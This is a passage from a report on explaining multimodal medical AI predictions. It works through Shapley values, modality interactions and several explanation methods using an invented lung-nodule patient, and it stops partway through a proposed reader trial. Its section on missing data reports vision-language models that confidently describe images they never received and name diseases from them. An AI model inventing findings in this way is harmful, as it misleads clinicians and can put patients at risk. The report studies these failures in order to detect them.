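A multimodal model can provide the common scale that the three separate models lacked, because developers can measure how much each modality changes the same output. For Mrs Hale, that output is the 80% probability that her nodule is a new lung cancer. Fusion, the step at which the model combines its modalities, partly determines what an explanation of that probability can contain.

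### Early, intermediate and late fusion

In late fusion, a separate model scores each modality, and a simple rule combines the scores, often by adding them with fixed weights. This is the easiest design to explain because the radiologist can check the image score, the molecular pathologist can check the genomic score, and anyone can read the weights. But a weighted sum can't represent interactions between findings, so the KRAS variant adds the same amount to Mrs Hale's total whether her nodule is spiky or smooth.

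In early fusion, the model receives all the data as one input, such as a long list of pixel values, coded words and gene measurements. Any value can then change how the model uses any other. An explanation can still estimate how much individual pixels, words or genes contributed, but the model never computes a separate image score that a radiologist could check.

In intermediate fusion, a separate network called an encoder condenses each modality into a list of numbers, and another network combines the lists. An explanation can treat each modality as a unit and also include interactions, the parts of the prediction that arise only when two inputs are present together. Tracing the result back to a nodule in an image or a phrase in the text takes another step.

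Researchers don't use these names consistently. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) uses "early fusion" for a model that joins the outputs of two encoders, which this report calls intermediate fusion. A hospital should therefore ask a developer what the model joins and at which step. Designs beyond late fusion are fairly recent in this field. *Pathomic Fusion* (2019) found little deep-learning work that used them to combine tissue images and genomic data.

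### Dividing the prediction among the modalities

To measure what each modality contributes, a developer can run the model on every combination of the three, hiding the modalities left out each time. This takes 2³ = 8 runs. The table gives invented results for Mrs Hale.

| Data the model receives | Probability of a new lung cancer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Scan | 0.30 |
| Note | 0.20 |
| Genomic data | 0.10 |
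| Scan and note | 0.40 |
| Scan and genomic data | 0.70 |
| Note and genomic data | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.80 |

Suppose the note also records a long history of smoking, so the note raises the probability despite the earlier bowel cancer. The genomic data add nothing by themselves, since KRAS variants occur in both cancers, but they add 0.40 if the model already has the scan.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, handles this by averaging over every order in which the modalities could arrive:

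φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of modalities, and v(S) is the model's output when it receives only the modalities in group S. The sum covers every group S that leaves out modality i, including the empty group. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the modalities in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is how much adding i to S changes the output. Three modalities have six possible orderings.

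| Order of arrival | Scan adds | Note adds | Genomic data add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan, note, genomic data | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Scan, genomic data, note | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Note, scan, genomic data | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Note, genomic data, scan | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Genomic data, scan, note | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Genomic data, note, scan | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.40** | **0.10** | **0.20** |

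The formula gives the same result for the genomic data: ⅓ × 0 + ⅙ × 0.40 + ⅙ × 0 + ⅓ × 0.40 = 0.20. The three credits add up to 0.70, the difference between the model's output with no data and its output with all the data.

The interaction between the scan and the genomic data is what the pair adds beyond the sum of what each adds alone:

v(scan, genomic) − v(scan) − v(genomic) + v(none) = 0.70 − 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.40

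The result is also 0.40 when the model has the note (0.80 − 0.40 − 0.20 + 0.20), and the other two pairs have no interaction. The prediction is therefore a starting value of 0.10, plus 0.20 from the scan, 0.10 from the note and 0.40 from the scan and genomic data together. The Shapley value splits that 0.40 equally between the two modalities, so the genomic data receive a credit of 0.20 despite adding nothing alone.

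### What side-by-side explanations would hide

Suppose the screen shows three panels, each based on one modality alone. The scan would add 20 percentage points, the note 10 and the genomic data none. Added to the starting 10%, these come to 40%, half the 80% the model predicts. The molecular pathologist would conclude that the KRAS variant made no difference and have little reason to check it again. Yet if the laboratory had reported the variant by mistake, correcting the report could cut the model's prediction to 40%.

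The developer could instead remove one modality at a time from the complete data. The probability would then fall by 60 points without the scan, 10 without the note and 40 without the genomic data. These falls add up to 110 points, more than the 70 to be explained, because the interaction counts towards both the scan and the genomic data.

Shapley values add up correctly but can still hide the interaction. A late-fusion model that added 0.40 for the scan, 0.10 for the note and 0.20 for the genomic data would have the same three credits, but the molecular pathologist could judge the variant's contribution without seeing the scan. In Mrs Hale's model, someone has to judge whether the variant should count for so much given how the nodule looks. A combined explanation therefore needs to show the interaction as well as the three credits.

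### How much do real models rely on interactions?

Mrs Hale's interaction is large because the example is invented. Swift and colleagues measured interactions in models that predict survival with glioma, a type of brain tumour, from microscope images and the activity of 12,778 genes. They compared four ways of combining the two types of data, using data from 575 patients. Interactions made up only 3.0% to 4.8% of the total contribution, while images made up about 40% and gene activity about 55%.

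The more elaborate designs ranked patients' survival much better, but not because they relied more on interactions. A model that joined the two lists of numbers ranked 64% of pairs of patients correctly and had an interaction share of 4.8%. One that multiplied the lists ranked 82% correctly, with an interaction share of 3.7%. More careful validation raised the simpler model's score to 71%, so part of the gap probably came from how the researchers had trained it. The measure can detect strong interactions, since it gave 99.7% on artificial data in which only the combination mattered.

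The interaction's share depends on how researchers calculate it. Swift and colleagues' published formula computes the total by adding the interaction to Shapley values that already include it. If Mrs Hale's model had only the scan and genomic data, that formula would give an interaction share of 0.20 / (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.20) = 25%. *MSCR* (2026) first subtracts the interactions from each modality's Shapley value. This leaves 0.20 for the scan, nothing for the genomic data and 0.40 for the interaction, which gives the interaction a share of 67%. With this method, the glioma shares would still be small, at roughly 6% to 10%, if all the contributions had the same sign.

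Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a late-fusion model starts at log-odds of −4, and the scan and the genomic data each add 2. The probability is 2% with neither, 12% with either one and 50% with both. Measured in probabilities, that is an interaction of about 28 points, even though the model simply adds the two contributions. Swift and colleagues avoid a similar problem by using the model's raw score, on which their late-fusion check gave an interaction of zero. Mrs Hale's interaction would appear on either scale, because her genomic data have no effect on their own but a large effect once the model has the scan.

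The interaction share is also low in other medical data. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a share of 1.34% on data from MIMIC, a critical care database. Training the model specifically to combine its modalities raised the share only to 2.54%.

If a model mostly adds up the contributions of each data type, separate explanations lose little, and Swift and colleagues argue that hospitals could then keep using them. But in the simplest glioma model, the interaction share had a mean of 4.8% and a standard deviation of 4.7%, so some patients' predictions relied on interactions much more than others'. The low average may also result from the design, since the encoders were trained separately and may have removed interactions before fusion. A hospital could calculate each patient's interaction share with only eight model runs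 and send cases with large shares to a radiologist and a molecular pathologist for joint review.

### Removing a modality requires a substitute

A model that expects three inputs usually can't run with one missing. To "remove" the genomic data, the developer has to replace them with something else, and the choice of replacement changes how much credit each input gets.

Suppose the figures for Mrs Hale came from replacing her sequencing report with one that lists no variants. Another developer might instead use reports from randomly chosen patients, half of whom have a KRAS variant, and average the results. With her scan alone, the model gives 0.30 without the variant and 0.70 with it, so the average is 0.50. With the scan and note, the average of 0.40 and 0.80 is 0.60. The values without the scan stay the same because the variant has no effect there. The genomic data's credit becomes:

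⅓ × 0 + ⅙ × (0.70 − 0.50) + ⅙ × 0 + ⅓ × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.10

The variant's credit falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the scan's rises from 0.40 to 0.50, and the interaction falls from 0.40 to 0.20. Mrs Hale's data, the model and its 80% output are unchanged. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares her with a patient who has no variant and the second with a typical patient. The display therefore has to state which comparison was used, just as it has to state the baseline for integrated gradients.

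Some substitutes for a missing modality are worse than others. In one glioma model, Swift and colleagues found an interaction share of 3.03% when they substituted an average patient's data, 3.51% with data from randomly chosen patients, and 12.13% with zeros. A list of zeros, like the grey square in occlusion, doesn't resemble real patient data. Even realistic data can create an impossible patient, such as one with a lung tumour on the scan and a sequencing report from a brain tumour.

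### Attention between image regions and gene groups

Models that predict cancer survival from tissue images and genomic data often use attention to connect the two. *HGASurv* (2026) describes two well-known examples. MCAT (2021) uses groups of genes with related functions to "query" regions of the image. SurvPath (2024) uses biological pathways instead of these broader groups and connects them densely with the image regions. Developers can display the attention weights as a map of which regions the model links to which genes.

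For each gene group, the model compares a list of numbers for the group with one for each region and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies each region's weight by that region's value to get the region's contribution to the next step. The map shows only the weights. Suppose, using single numbers for simplicity, that a growth pathway gives three regions weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that their values are 0.1, 2.0 and 0.3. Their contributions are then 0.07, 0.40 and 0.03. The map would highlight the first region, although the second contributed almost six times as much.

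Attention weights add up to 1 even when no region is relevant to the pathway, so some region can always look important. In the glioma model that used attention, Swift and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between the attention weights and the measured interactions. A pathologist can use an attention map to choose where to look, but the map isn't evidence that a region and a pathway together raised the risk.

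Newer models make these maps easier to read. *ProtoPathway* (Gallagher-Syed, Pitzalis and colleagues, 2026) groups the image regions into a small set of typical tissue patterns and connects each pattern to pathways, so a pathologist can read one compact table rather than thousands of links. The paper reports survival predictions at least as good as those of competing models in tests on five groups of cancer patients. The table still contains attention weights, so the same caution applies.

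Most of these models leave out text. *PS3* (2025) combines tissue images, pathology reports and biological pathways, so it covers all three kinds of data in Mrs Hale's file. Only one of the multimodal models it was compared with used text, and that one used no genomic data. However, PS3 predicts survival, and a model that uses all three kinds of data doesn't necessarily explain how it combined them.

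### Hiding parts of the input

The eight-run calculation treats the whole scan as one unit, so it can't show that the nodule was the part that mattered. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) applies the same interaction formula to small parts of an image and single words. It divides the image into 49 patches and estimates the interaction between each patch and each word. With ten words, an exact calculation would need more than 10¹⁷ combinations, so the method samples up to 128, which takes about 70 seconds per case on a laptop.

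For their medical test, Wang and Wang used facial photographs of patients with rare genetic syndromes and a model that was right on 63% of a sample of 500. When the model recognised Cornelia de Lange syndrome in one patient, 54% of the total interaction was positive, with strong positive values around the eyes and between the eyebrows, where the syndrome has visible signs. The figure was 46% for another patient with the same syndrome, whom the model misdiagnosed. Wang and Wang suggest that such patterns can reveal why a model failed.

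Their other examples show that the percentage doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. On everyday photographs, it was 62% for one wrong answer and 41% for a correct one. The text in the medical test was a question about the diagnosis rather than a clinical note, so the interactions don't show how a model would weigh a patient's history against her scan. The method considers only pairs. It also replaces hidden patches with zeros, which inflated the interactions in the glioma study. The formula that defines the interaction halves it, but the sampling formula doesn't, so Mrs Hale's 0.40 could appear as 0.20 or 0.40, depending on which formula the software uses.

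Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, hide random selections of image regions, words and measurements such as heart rate, and record the model's output each time. They then fit a simple formula to the results:

output ≈ β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …

Each z is 1 if that part is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and its β is the part's contribution. Inputs closer to the original get more weight. A penalty pushes small contributions to zero and can remove a whole modality at once, which keeps the explanation short. To get a modality's share, the researchers add up the sizes of its contributions and divide by the total for all modalities.

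Their medical test covered 24 findings on chest X-rays. On average, the image accounted for 68% of the total, the clinical text for 26% and the vital signs for 6%. In 23 of the 24 cases, at least one of the eight most important image regions overlapped the area a radiologist had marked. This standard is lenient, since an overlap of a tenth of the region was enough. The researchers included only confident predictions for which a radiologist had marked the disease, so the test doesn't show what the explanation looks like for a false alarm.

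One case shows why a combined explanation can be useful. The model gave a 97.7% probability of edema (here, fluid in the lungs), and almost all of the clinical text's contribution came from the word "edema". The next word contributed less than 1% as much. A heatmap of the X-ray alone could have suggested that the model had found the fluid in the image. A radiologist who sees the influence of the word "edema" knows that the model may largely be repeating what the referring doctor suspected.

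To explain one model's answers to questions about everyday photographs, LEMON needed about 2,700 model runs per explanation, compared with 96,000 and 181,000 for two other multimodal methods. But the ranking of the parts changed when the researchers repeated the procedure (average rank correlation 0.68), so a radiologist who opened the same case twice might see different regions highlighted.

A more basic limit is that the formula only adds up a separate contribution from each type of data. Fitted to Mrs Hale's eight results, with equal weight on each and no penalty, it would give contributions of 0.40 for the scan, 0.10 for the note and 0.20 for the genomic data. These are the same as the Shapley values, and they don't show that the variant mattered only in combination with the scan. Qin and colleagues did not test the method on genomic data.

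### Building the selection into the model

The methods above explain a model after training. *SMILE* (Yang, Schmatz and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the explanation part of the prediction. For each modality, a selector network scores every element and keeps a fixed number, such as 30 genes or 30 image patches. The encoders and the final classifier then work from the selected elements. Training rewards correct predictions and penalises how much information the selection keeps.

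They tested the design on five datasets, two of which included genomic data in a broad sense. In those two, the model combined gene activity, chemical marks on DNA and microRNA (short RNA molecules that regulate genes) to identify breast cancer subtypes and Alzheimer's disease. It was right for 87.3% and 85.1% of patients, respectively. In another dataset, it used chest CT scans and clinical measurements to predict how severe COVID-19 would become, with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for the best earlier model. None of the five datasets combined genomic data with images or text.

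The selection carried useful information. When the researchers replaced the selectors with random choices, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 70.7% for breast cancer and from 92.4% to 80.3% for COVID-19. They also cite studies that connect many of the selected genes to breast cancer, but this only makes the selection plausible, because many genes have some published connection to the disease.

A built-in selection doesn't guarantee that the discarded data had no influence. The selector reads the whole input before it chooses, so the choice itself can pass information to the classifier. For example, the selector could learn to keep patches from the left lung in severe cases and from the right lung in mild ones. If the prediction depended only on the selected patches, keeping only those patches should leave it unchanged. But in the COVID-19 test, doing this lowered the model's confidence by an average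 of 30%. The fall was smaller than with two standard methods applied afterwards (36% and 48%), but it is large for a model that is supposed to have used only those patches. Perhaps the selector chose differently when it received the reduced image.

For Mrs Hale, SMILE might select the nodule and the KRAS variant, so both specialists would know what to check. But it wouldn't show that the variant mattered only because of the nodule. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method leaves the relationships between modalities implicit, and they plan to model interactions in future work.

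### Writing the explanation in words

Petridis, Margaritis and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic AI in Medicine; improved performance and explainability*, describe xHAIM, which turns images and notes into text before it makes a prediction. It works in four steps:

1. It searches the patient's record for passages relevant to the task, such as those that mention "infiltrate" when the task is to detect pneumonia. A vision-language model describes the images, using the reports that came with them.
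2. A language model summarises the passages.
3. A conventional prediction model combines the summaries with demographic data, vital signs and laboratory results.
4. A language model writes an explanation from the summaries, the prediction and medical reference material, with citations to the patient's documents.

The researchers tested it on critical care records from the MIMIC-IV database. They measured performance as AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it. The average AUC over five tasks was 90.3%, compared with 79.9% for the earlier system, HAIM. Without fine-tuning (further training) of the model that encodes the summaries, the average was 83.7%.

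The average combines very different results. The AUC rose by 14 to 19 points for three diagnoses that doctors make from chest X-rays, but by only about 1 point for death within 48 hours and for length of stay. The records included radiology reports, which can already contain the diagnosis. In one published example, xHAIM predicted fluid around the lungs and cited several reports that stated this finding. Much of the improvement may therefore come from finding the answer in the record, which helps with searching but is little evidence of how well the system would diagnose a new scan that no radiologist has read.

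Two of the researchers rated 50 explanations for each of two tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. For fluid around the lungs, their average scores were 4.26 and 4.00 for citations and 3.84 and 3.80 for overall quality. These ratings don't measure faithfulness. The language model can only guess at the prediction model's reasons. In an example about the risk of death, it wrote that the prediction model "likely weighed" a recent improvement more heavily than the patient's heart disease.

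The citations are still useful, because a clinician can open the cited document and check it. xHAIM used no genomic data. If a similar system cited Mrs Hale's CT report and her sequencing report, each specialist could confirm one citation, but neither would learn that the probability would be 40% without the variant.

The table compares what each method could show about that interaction, assuming that developers extended it to her data.

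| Method | Data in its medical tests | Genomic data? | What it could show about the scan and the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (MCAT, SurvPath) | Tissue images and gene groups or pathways | Yes | A link between a region and a gene group, but not its effect on the probability |
| MultiSHAP | Facial photographs and questions | No | The interaction between the nodule and the variant |
| LEMON | Chest X-rays, clinical text and vital signs | No | A separate contribution for each, with no interaction |
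| SMILE | Omics data; CT and clinical measurements; eye images; brain scans | Yes, but never with images or text | That the model selected both |
| xHAIM | Notes, chest X-rays, vital signs and other records | No | A paragraph that cites both reports |

Until a method handles all three modalities in this detail, a developer could combine the interaction formula with the methods for single modalities. Suppose the model gives Mrs Hale 0.80 with all her data, 0.24 if the developer covers only the nodule, 0.40 if the developer removes only the KRAS variant, and 0.23 with both changes. The interaction between the nodule and the variant is then 0.80 − 0.24 − 0.40 + 0.23 = 0.39, almost all of the 0.40 interaction between the complete scan and the genomic data. This takes only three more runs of the model. The radiologist and the molecular pathologist can then discuss whether this variant, in a nodule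 that looks like this, should raise the probability by about 40 points.

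## What is still unknown about combined explanations, and how could it be found out?

A few extra runs of the model can show Mrs Hale's doctors that the KRAS variant and the appearance of the nodule together added about 40 percentage points. But researchers don't yet know whether explanations like this reliably describe what a model did, or what they should show when data are missing or contradictory. They also don't know how to express several kinds of uncertainty at once, who should check the result, or whether clinicians would catch more errors with these explanations.

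### Does the explanation show how the model combined its inputs?

Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, argues that researchers should stop relying on a separate explanation for each modality. In his example, a model given a chest X-ray and a clinical note predicts pneumonia from the phrase "common cold" in the note and ignores the X-ray. The model still appears to have used both, because one display colours the lungs and another highlights words in the note. Researchers still explain modalities separately, as *Explainable AI-Driven Analysis of Radiology Reports Using Text and Image Data* does for text and images.

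The pneumonia model is hypothetical. As evidence that such failures happen, Agarwal cites a 2021 review for the claim that some radiology systems predict disease from the standard wording of reports, without meaningfully assessing the image. That review covers software that processes the text of radiology reports, so it is weak evidence about models that also receive the image.

Newer experiments test this directly. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then changed the X-ray while keeping each question the same. The table shows how often one system, MedGemma-1.5-4B, then changed an answer that had been correct.

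| Change to the X-ray | Ideal result | Correct answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Another patient's X-ray, same correct answer | None change | 23.9% |
| Another patient's X-ray, opposite correct answer | All change | 53.5% |
| Black box over the finding that radiologists had marked | More change than with a box elsewhere | 33.5% |
| Black box of the same size in a far corner | None change | 5.6% |
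| Black box of the same size in a matching part of the chest | None change | 15.3% |

The model used the X-ray, since it changed its answer more often when the correct answer changed and when the box covered the finding. But it kept nearly half of its correct answers when the new X-ray made them wrong. Three other systems showed a similar pattern, but LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question, and Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often whether or not the correct answer had changed.

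Accuracy scores can hide this. A language model that never received an X-ray answered 55.3% of the questions correctly, outscoring two of the models that did receive one. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues report that four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy on image tests when the images were missing. Some of that is luck, since on a yes-or-no test, a model that is right 80% of the time with images and guesses without them would keep 63% of its accuracy.

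The more worrying result for explanations came from a small text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on questions and answers from a chest X-ray test. Although the model never received an image, it scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average, and its written reasoning was sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

Agarwal proposes three criteria for a good multimodal explanation:

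- **Modality influence.** If removing a modality changes the prediction, the explanation for that modality should change too. In symbols, ΔE ≥ αΔf − β, where Δf is the change in the prediction, ΔE is the change in the explanation, and α and β are constants.
- **Faithfulness.** Keeping only what the explanation highlights in a modality should barely change the prediction, and removing only those parts should change it considerably.
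- **Stability.** A small change that leaves the meaning of the data intact should barely change the explanation, including the explanations for the other modalities.

The formula for modality influence sets only a minimum for the influence an explanation attributes to a modality. In the pneumonia example, removing the X-ray doesn't change the prediction, so Δf is zero and any heatmap satisfies the formula. The formula would detect an explanation that hid the X-ray's influence but not one that exaggerated it, so it also needs a maximum. The faithfulness criterion would detect the misleading heatmap, because blacking out the coloured part of the lungs would leave the prediction unchanged.

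These formulas would still not detect Mrs Hale's interaction, because each alters one modality and leaves the others complete. Removing her variant lowers the prediction from 80% to 40%, so a display that only labelled the variant as important could pass. A tester would also have to remove the scan and check that the explanation then assigned the variant no importance. Agarwal describes such a test in words, but his formula compares explanations only for the modality that the tester removes.

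Stability is harder to define for genomic data than for images. Brightening a scan slightly usually doesn't change its meaning, but changing one DNA letter can turn a harmless sequence into one that drives a cancer. Molecular pathologists would have to decide which changes don't affect the meaning.

Faithfulness is hard to test mainly because nobody knows the true interactions inside a model trained on hospital data. Agarwal suggests synthetic tasks in which researchers know what each modality contributes. For example, researchers could write a model with a fixed rule that the variant adds 40 points if the nodule is spiky and nothing if it is smooth, then check which explanation methods recover the rule. They would need to build the rule into the model as well as the data, because a model that learned from synthetic patients might find a shortcut. An explanation that revealed the shortcut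 would then be right even though it contradicted the rule behind the data.

Researchers could then test explanations of a real model on, say, 200 past patients. They would replace each sequencing report with one from a patient with the same variant, then with one from a patient without it. If an explanation attributed 40 points of the prediction to the variant, replacing the report with one that lacked the variant should lower the prediction by about 40. They could also edit the note so that it contradicted the scan, for instance by calling a spiky nodule smooth. The average gap between the expected and actual changes would measure how faithful the explanations were.

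The choice of replacement matters for scans too, because a very different scan could change the answer for irrelevant reasons. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) describes a training method that pairs each image with a similar-looking one that has a different label. Choosing replacement scans this way would make the test stricter.

### What should the screen show when data are missing or conflict?

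Genomic data are often missing because doctors order tests in sequence and only some patients reach molecular testing. Banerji, Shah and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clinicians must participate in the development of multimodal AI* that a late-fusion model can leave out a missing modality, but early- and intermediate-fusion models need an adjustment, such as filling in the missing data.

If Mrs Hale's sequencing results had not arrived, the model could average over other patients' results, which gives 60% in the earlier example. Displaying "40% without the variant, 80% with it" would be more useful, because her doctors could then see whether the test might change her treatment and so be worth waiting for.

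The decision to order a test can also influence the model. Banerji and colleagues warn that databases with many tests per patient contain too many people with serious disease. Suppose the model gives Mrs Hale 30% if nobody ordered sequencing, 40% if the report lists no variants and 80% if it lists her KRAS variant. Of the 50 points between 30% and 80%, 10 come from the decision to order the test and 40 from her KRAS variant. If the screen attributed all 50 points to "genomic data", it would present the doctors' own suspicion as molecular evidence.

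Some models describe images they were never given. When Asadi and colleagues asked models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about missing images, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers also repeatedly asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image. It named diseases more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a scan failed to upload, a doctor could receive a detailed explanation of an image the model never had.

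Training may encourage this. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) shows mathematically that the training penalty for ignoring the image equals the information the image adds beyond the question. If the question nearly determines the answer, a model can ignore the image with little penalty. Across ten subject areas, having the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points.

A model can decline to answer when it has no X-ray, but not always reliably. Lotfinia and colleagues found that Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present when they gave it no image. When they substituted a photograph of a cat, it responded 1,562 times that it could not answer "because there is no chest". When they substituted random noise, it declined only 840 times, and whenever it answered a question about a finding, it answered no.

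Hospitals can prevent the simplest version of this failure by checking that every file has arrived before they run the model. Asadi and colleagues also describe a companion study in which software compared a model's answers with and without the image. In a system for heart images, this reduced the rate of invented descriptions to zero without lowering diagnostic accuracy. Researchers could run a similar test for genomic data by giving a model 100 referral letters that mention a sequencing report without attaching it, and counting how often the model describes the missing results.

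A single probability can also hide conflicting data. Suppose two patients each have a 50% probability of a new lung cancer. For one, none of the data point either way. For the other, the scan raises the log-odds by 3 and the genomic data lower them by 3. The first patient needs more evidence, but for the second, someone should check whether one result is wrong or belongs to another patient. A display that shows the size and direction of each contribution would let clinicians tell the two cases apart.

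Real conflicts between scans, notes and sequencing reports are difficult to study because doctors may never learn which evidence was misleading. Researchers could instead create conflicts. They could take the files of 60 patients, each with one of two confirmed diagnoses, and in half of the files replace the scan, note or sequencing report with one from a patient with the other diagnosis. Specialists would see either the AI's probability alone or the probability with the contribution of each type of data, then say whether anything in the file was wrong. The researchers would count how many replacements the specialists found and how many genuine results they wrongly rejected. The unaltered files should include some unusual patients, or specialists could score well by treating every conflict as an error.

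### How can one explanation express different kinds of uncertainty?

Mrs Hale's scan could be blurred, or her tumour could have a variant of unknown significance, a DNA change that laboratories cannot yet classify as harmful or harmless. A repeat scan could give a clear image within days. Repeating the sequencing would probably give the same result, and the variant's meaning might remain unclear until researchers had seen it in more patients.

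A single probability does not show this difference. Suppose a model gives 80% if the nodule is spiky and 50% if it is smooth, and the blur makes both equally likely. The average is 65%. Another patient has a clear scan, but the model gives 80% if a variant is harmful and 50% if it is harmless. If both are equally likely, the average is again 65%. Only the first patient would benefit from another scan.

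Third, the model can be uncertain because it has learned from few similar patients. If 20 versions of the model, each trained on a different sample of patients, gave Mrs Hale probabilities between 40% and 90%, a sharper scan or a better-understood variant might not narrow that range.

Banerji and colleagues report that teams of clinicians and data scientists have identified conformal prediction as well suited to clinical oversight. It gives the doctor a set of possible diagnoses, which shows that the model is uncertain but not whether the cause is the scan, the variant or the model. The model's confidence may not help the doctor judge its evidence either. Lotfinia and colleagues found that the systems that used the image were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the part of the X-ray that radiologists had marked. Asking a language model to describe the uncertainty doesn't solve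 this, since *Imaging-anchored multiomics in cardiovascular disease* lists a lack of calibrated uncertainty among the current limitations of such models.

Laboratories sometimes classify a genetic variant years after first reporting its significance as unknown. Researchers could take such cases from hospital archives, run a model with the old classification, and check whether its probabilities matched the confirmed diagnoses. They could also blur sharp scans by known amounts. Because they would know the source of the uncertainty, they could test whether a display identified it correctly.

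Researchers could then ask clinicians what they would do next, such as repeat the scan, consult the laboratory or start treatment, and count how often they chose a step that could reduce the uncertainty. The results might be too optimistic for very rare variants, because laboratories can more easily classify variants that many patients have.

### Who can check the combined result?

Pahud de Mortanges, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Orchestrating explainable artificial intelligence for multimodal and longitudinal data in medical imaging*, propose an "XAI orchestrator" (XAI stands for explainable AI). They modelled it on the meetings in which specialists discuss cancer cases. A language model would collect the patient's data, the prediction and the explanation for each modality, and turn them into one account. The proposed properties include being:

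- adaptive, so that it works with whatever data a patient has
- hierarchical, so that a doctor can start with a summary and ask for more detail
- interactive, so that the doctor can ask follow-up questions
- uncertainty-aware, so that it takes account of incomplete, old or noisy data.

The last property could make the explanation less faithful. Pahud de Mortanges and colleagues want the orchestrator to give explanations less weight when the underlying data are poor. But if the model relied heavily on a blurred scan, giving the scan less weight in the explanation would hide that reliance. It would be safer to show the model's reliance on the scan and the scan's quality separately.

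They also suggest training the orchestrator on recorded discussions between specialists. This could make its language familiar to doctors, but it might also teach the orchestrator to give the reasons a doctor would give, regardless of how the prediction model reached its result. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* recommends limiting generated explanations to calculated attributions and approved medical knowledge, and recording the source of each statement. These safeguards would make invented reasons easier to detect, but they would not add an interaction that the attributions had left out.

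Pahud de Mortanges and colleagues did not build the full system, and there appears to be no published test of such a system with clinicians. Other papers describe parts of it. *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (2026) describes a program that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to match a user's question with a suitable explanation method. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* describes a language model that coordinates separate programs for molecular data, lifestyle risks and combined explanations, and alerts clinicians to missing tests. Developers also lack ready-made tools. Of the 15 explanation toolkits that Pahud de Mortanges and colleagues compared at the end of 2023, only Captum explicitly supported joint processing of different data types.

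Even with a perfect orchestrator, Mrs Hale's doctors would still have to decide whether the interaction made medical sense, and they could compare it with patient records. In her model, the variant raises the probability from 40% to 80%, which multiplies the odds by 6. Suppose that, among patients with similar nodules and histories, 30% of new lung cancers and 10% of bowel cancers that have spread carry the variant. The variant should then multiply the odds by (30/70) ÷ (10/90), or about 3.9, giving a probability of 72% instead of 80%.

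With 200 patients of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for that factor would run from about 2.2 to 6.7, which is too wide to rule out the model's factor of 6. With 400 of each, it would run from about 2.6 to 5.7, which excludes 6. Hospitals would probably have to pool their records to find that many similar patients.

Banerji and colleagues want clinicians to help develop these models from the start. They cite a systematic review of AI tools in which 22% of studies involved clinicians throughout development and 82% involved them in deployment. The review covered only tools whose developers had directly sought clinicians' input, so the 22% figure would probably be lower across all medical AI tools.

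Clinicians can prevent mistakes that developers might not recognise. Banerji and colleagues give the example of a filter that removes white areas from microscope slides. The filter helps to find tumours but is harmful in fatty liver disease, where the white areas include the fat cells that matter. For Mrs Hale's model, a molecular pathologist could help decide whether an explanation should compare her with a patient who has no variants or with a typical patient. But much of the evidence for involving clinicians is about their trust in the finished tool, and doctors who helped build a model might also become less suspicious of it.

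A small study could show what specialists gain by checking the explanation together. Twelve radiologists and 12 molecular pathologists would each review 30 cases alone and record their answers, then discuss the same cases in pairs. The researchers would count the errors that a pair found but neither member had found alone, the correct outputs that a pair came to reject through discussion, and the extra minutes per case. If discussion helped mainly when the interaction was large, a hospital could reserve it for those patients.

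### Do combined explanations help clinicians catch more errors?

Several clinicians surveyed in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) asked for explanations that cover more than one kind of data. However, there appears to be no published reader study of explanations that combine imaging, text and genomic data.

The closest studies each lack something. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) included physicians' assessments of explanations, but its "modalities" were different types of MRI scan. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a review, found only two studies that linked imaging features to biological information such as gene activity. Petridis and colleagues extended their ratings of xHAIM to 1,000 explanations by using ChatGPT to rate them, but a good rating doesn't show that a doctor would reject a wrong prediction. In Lotfinia and colleagues'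 reader study, radiologists competed with the models instead of using the models' explanations.

A trial could fill this gap by asking pairs of specialists, each a radiologist and a molecular pathologist, to decide whether lung tumours had started in the lung or spread from the bowel. All pairs would have the scan, the note and the sequencing report. In three sessions at least four weeks apart, each pair would use three displays in random order:

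| Display | What the pair sees |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | The model's probability |
| Separate explanations | The probability, with a heatmap, highlighted phrases and a score for each variant |
| Combined explanation | The same material, plus each modality's contribution and the interactions between them |

Each session would have 24 new cases with confirmed diagnoses, and the model would be wrong on nine. The researchers would rotate the cases so that each appeared equally often with each display. The nine errors would include three of each kind:

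- **Reading errors**, in which the model mistakes a smooth nodule for a spiky one. The radiologist could find these alone.
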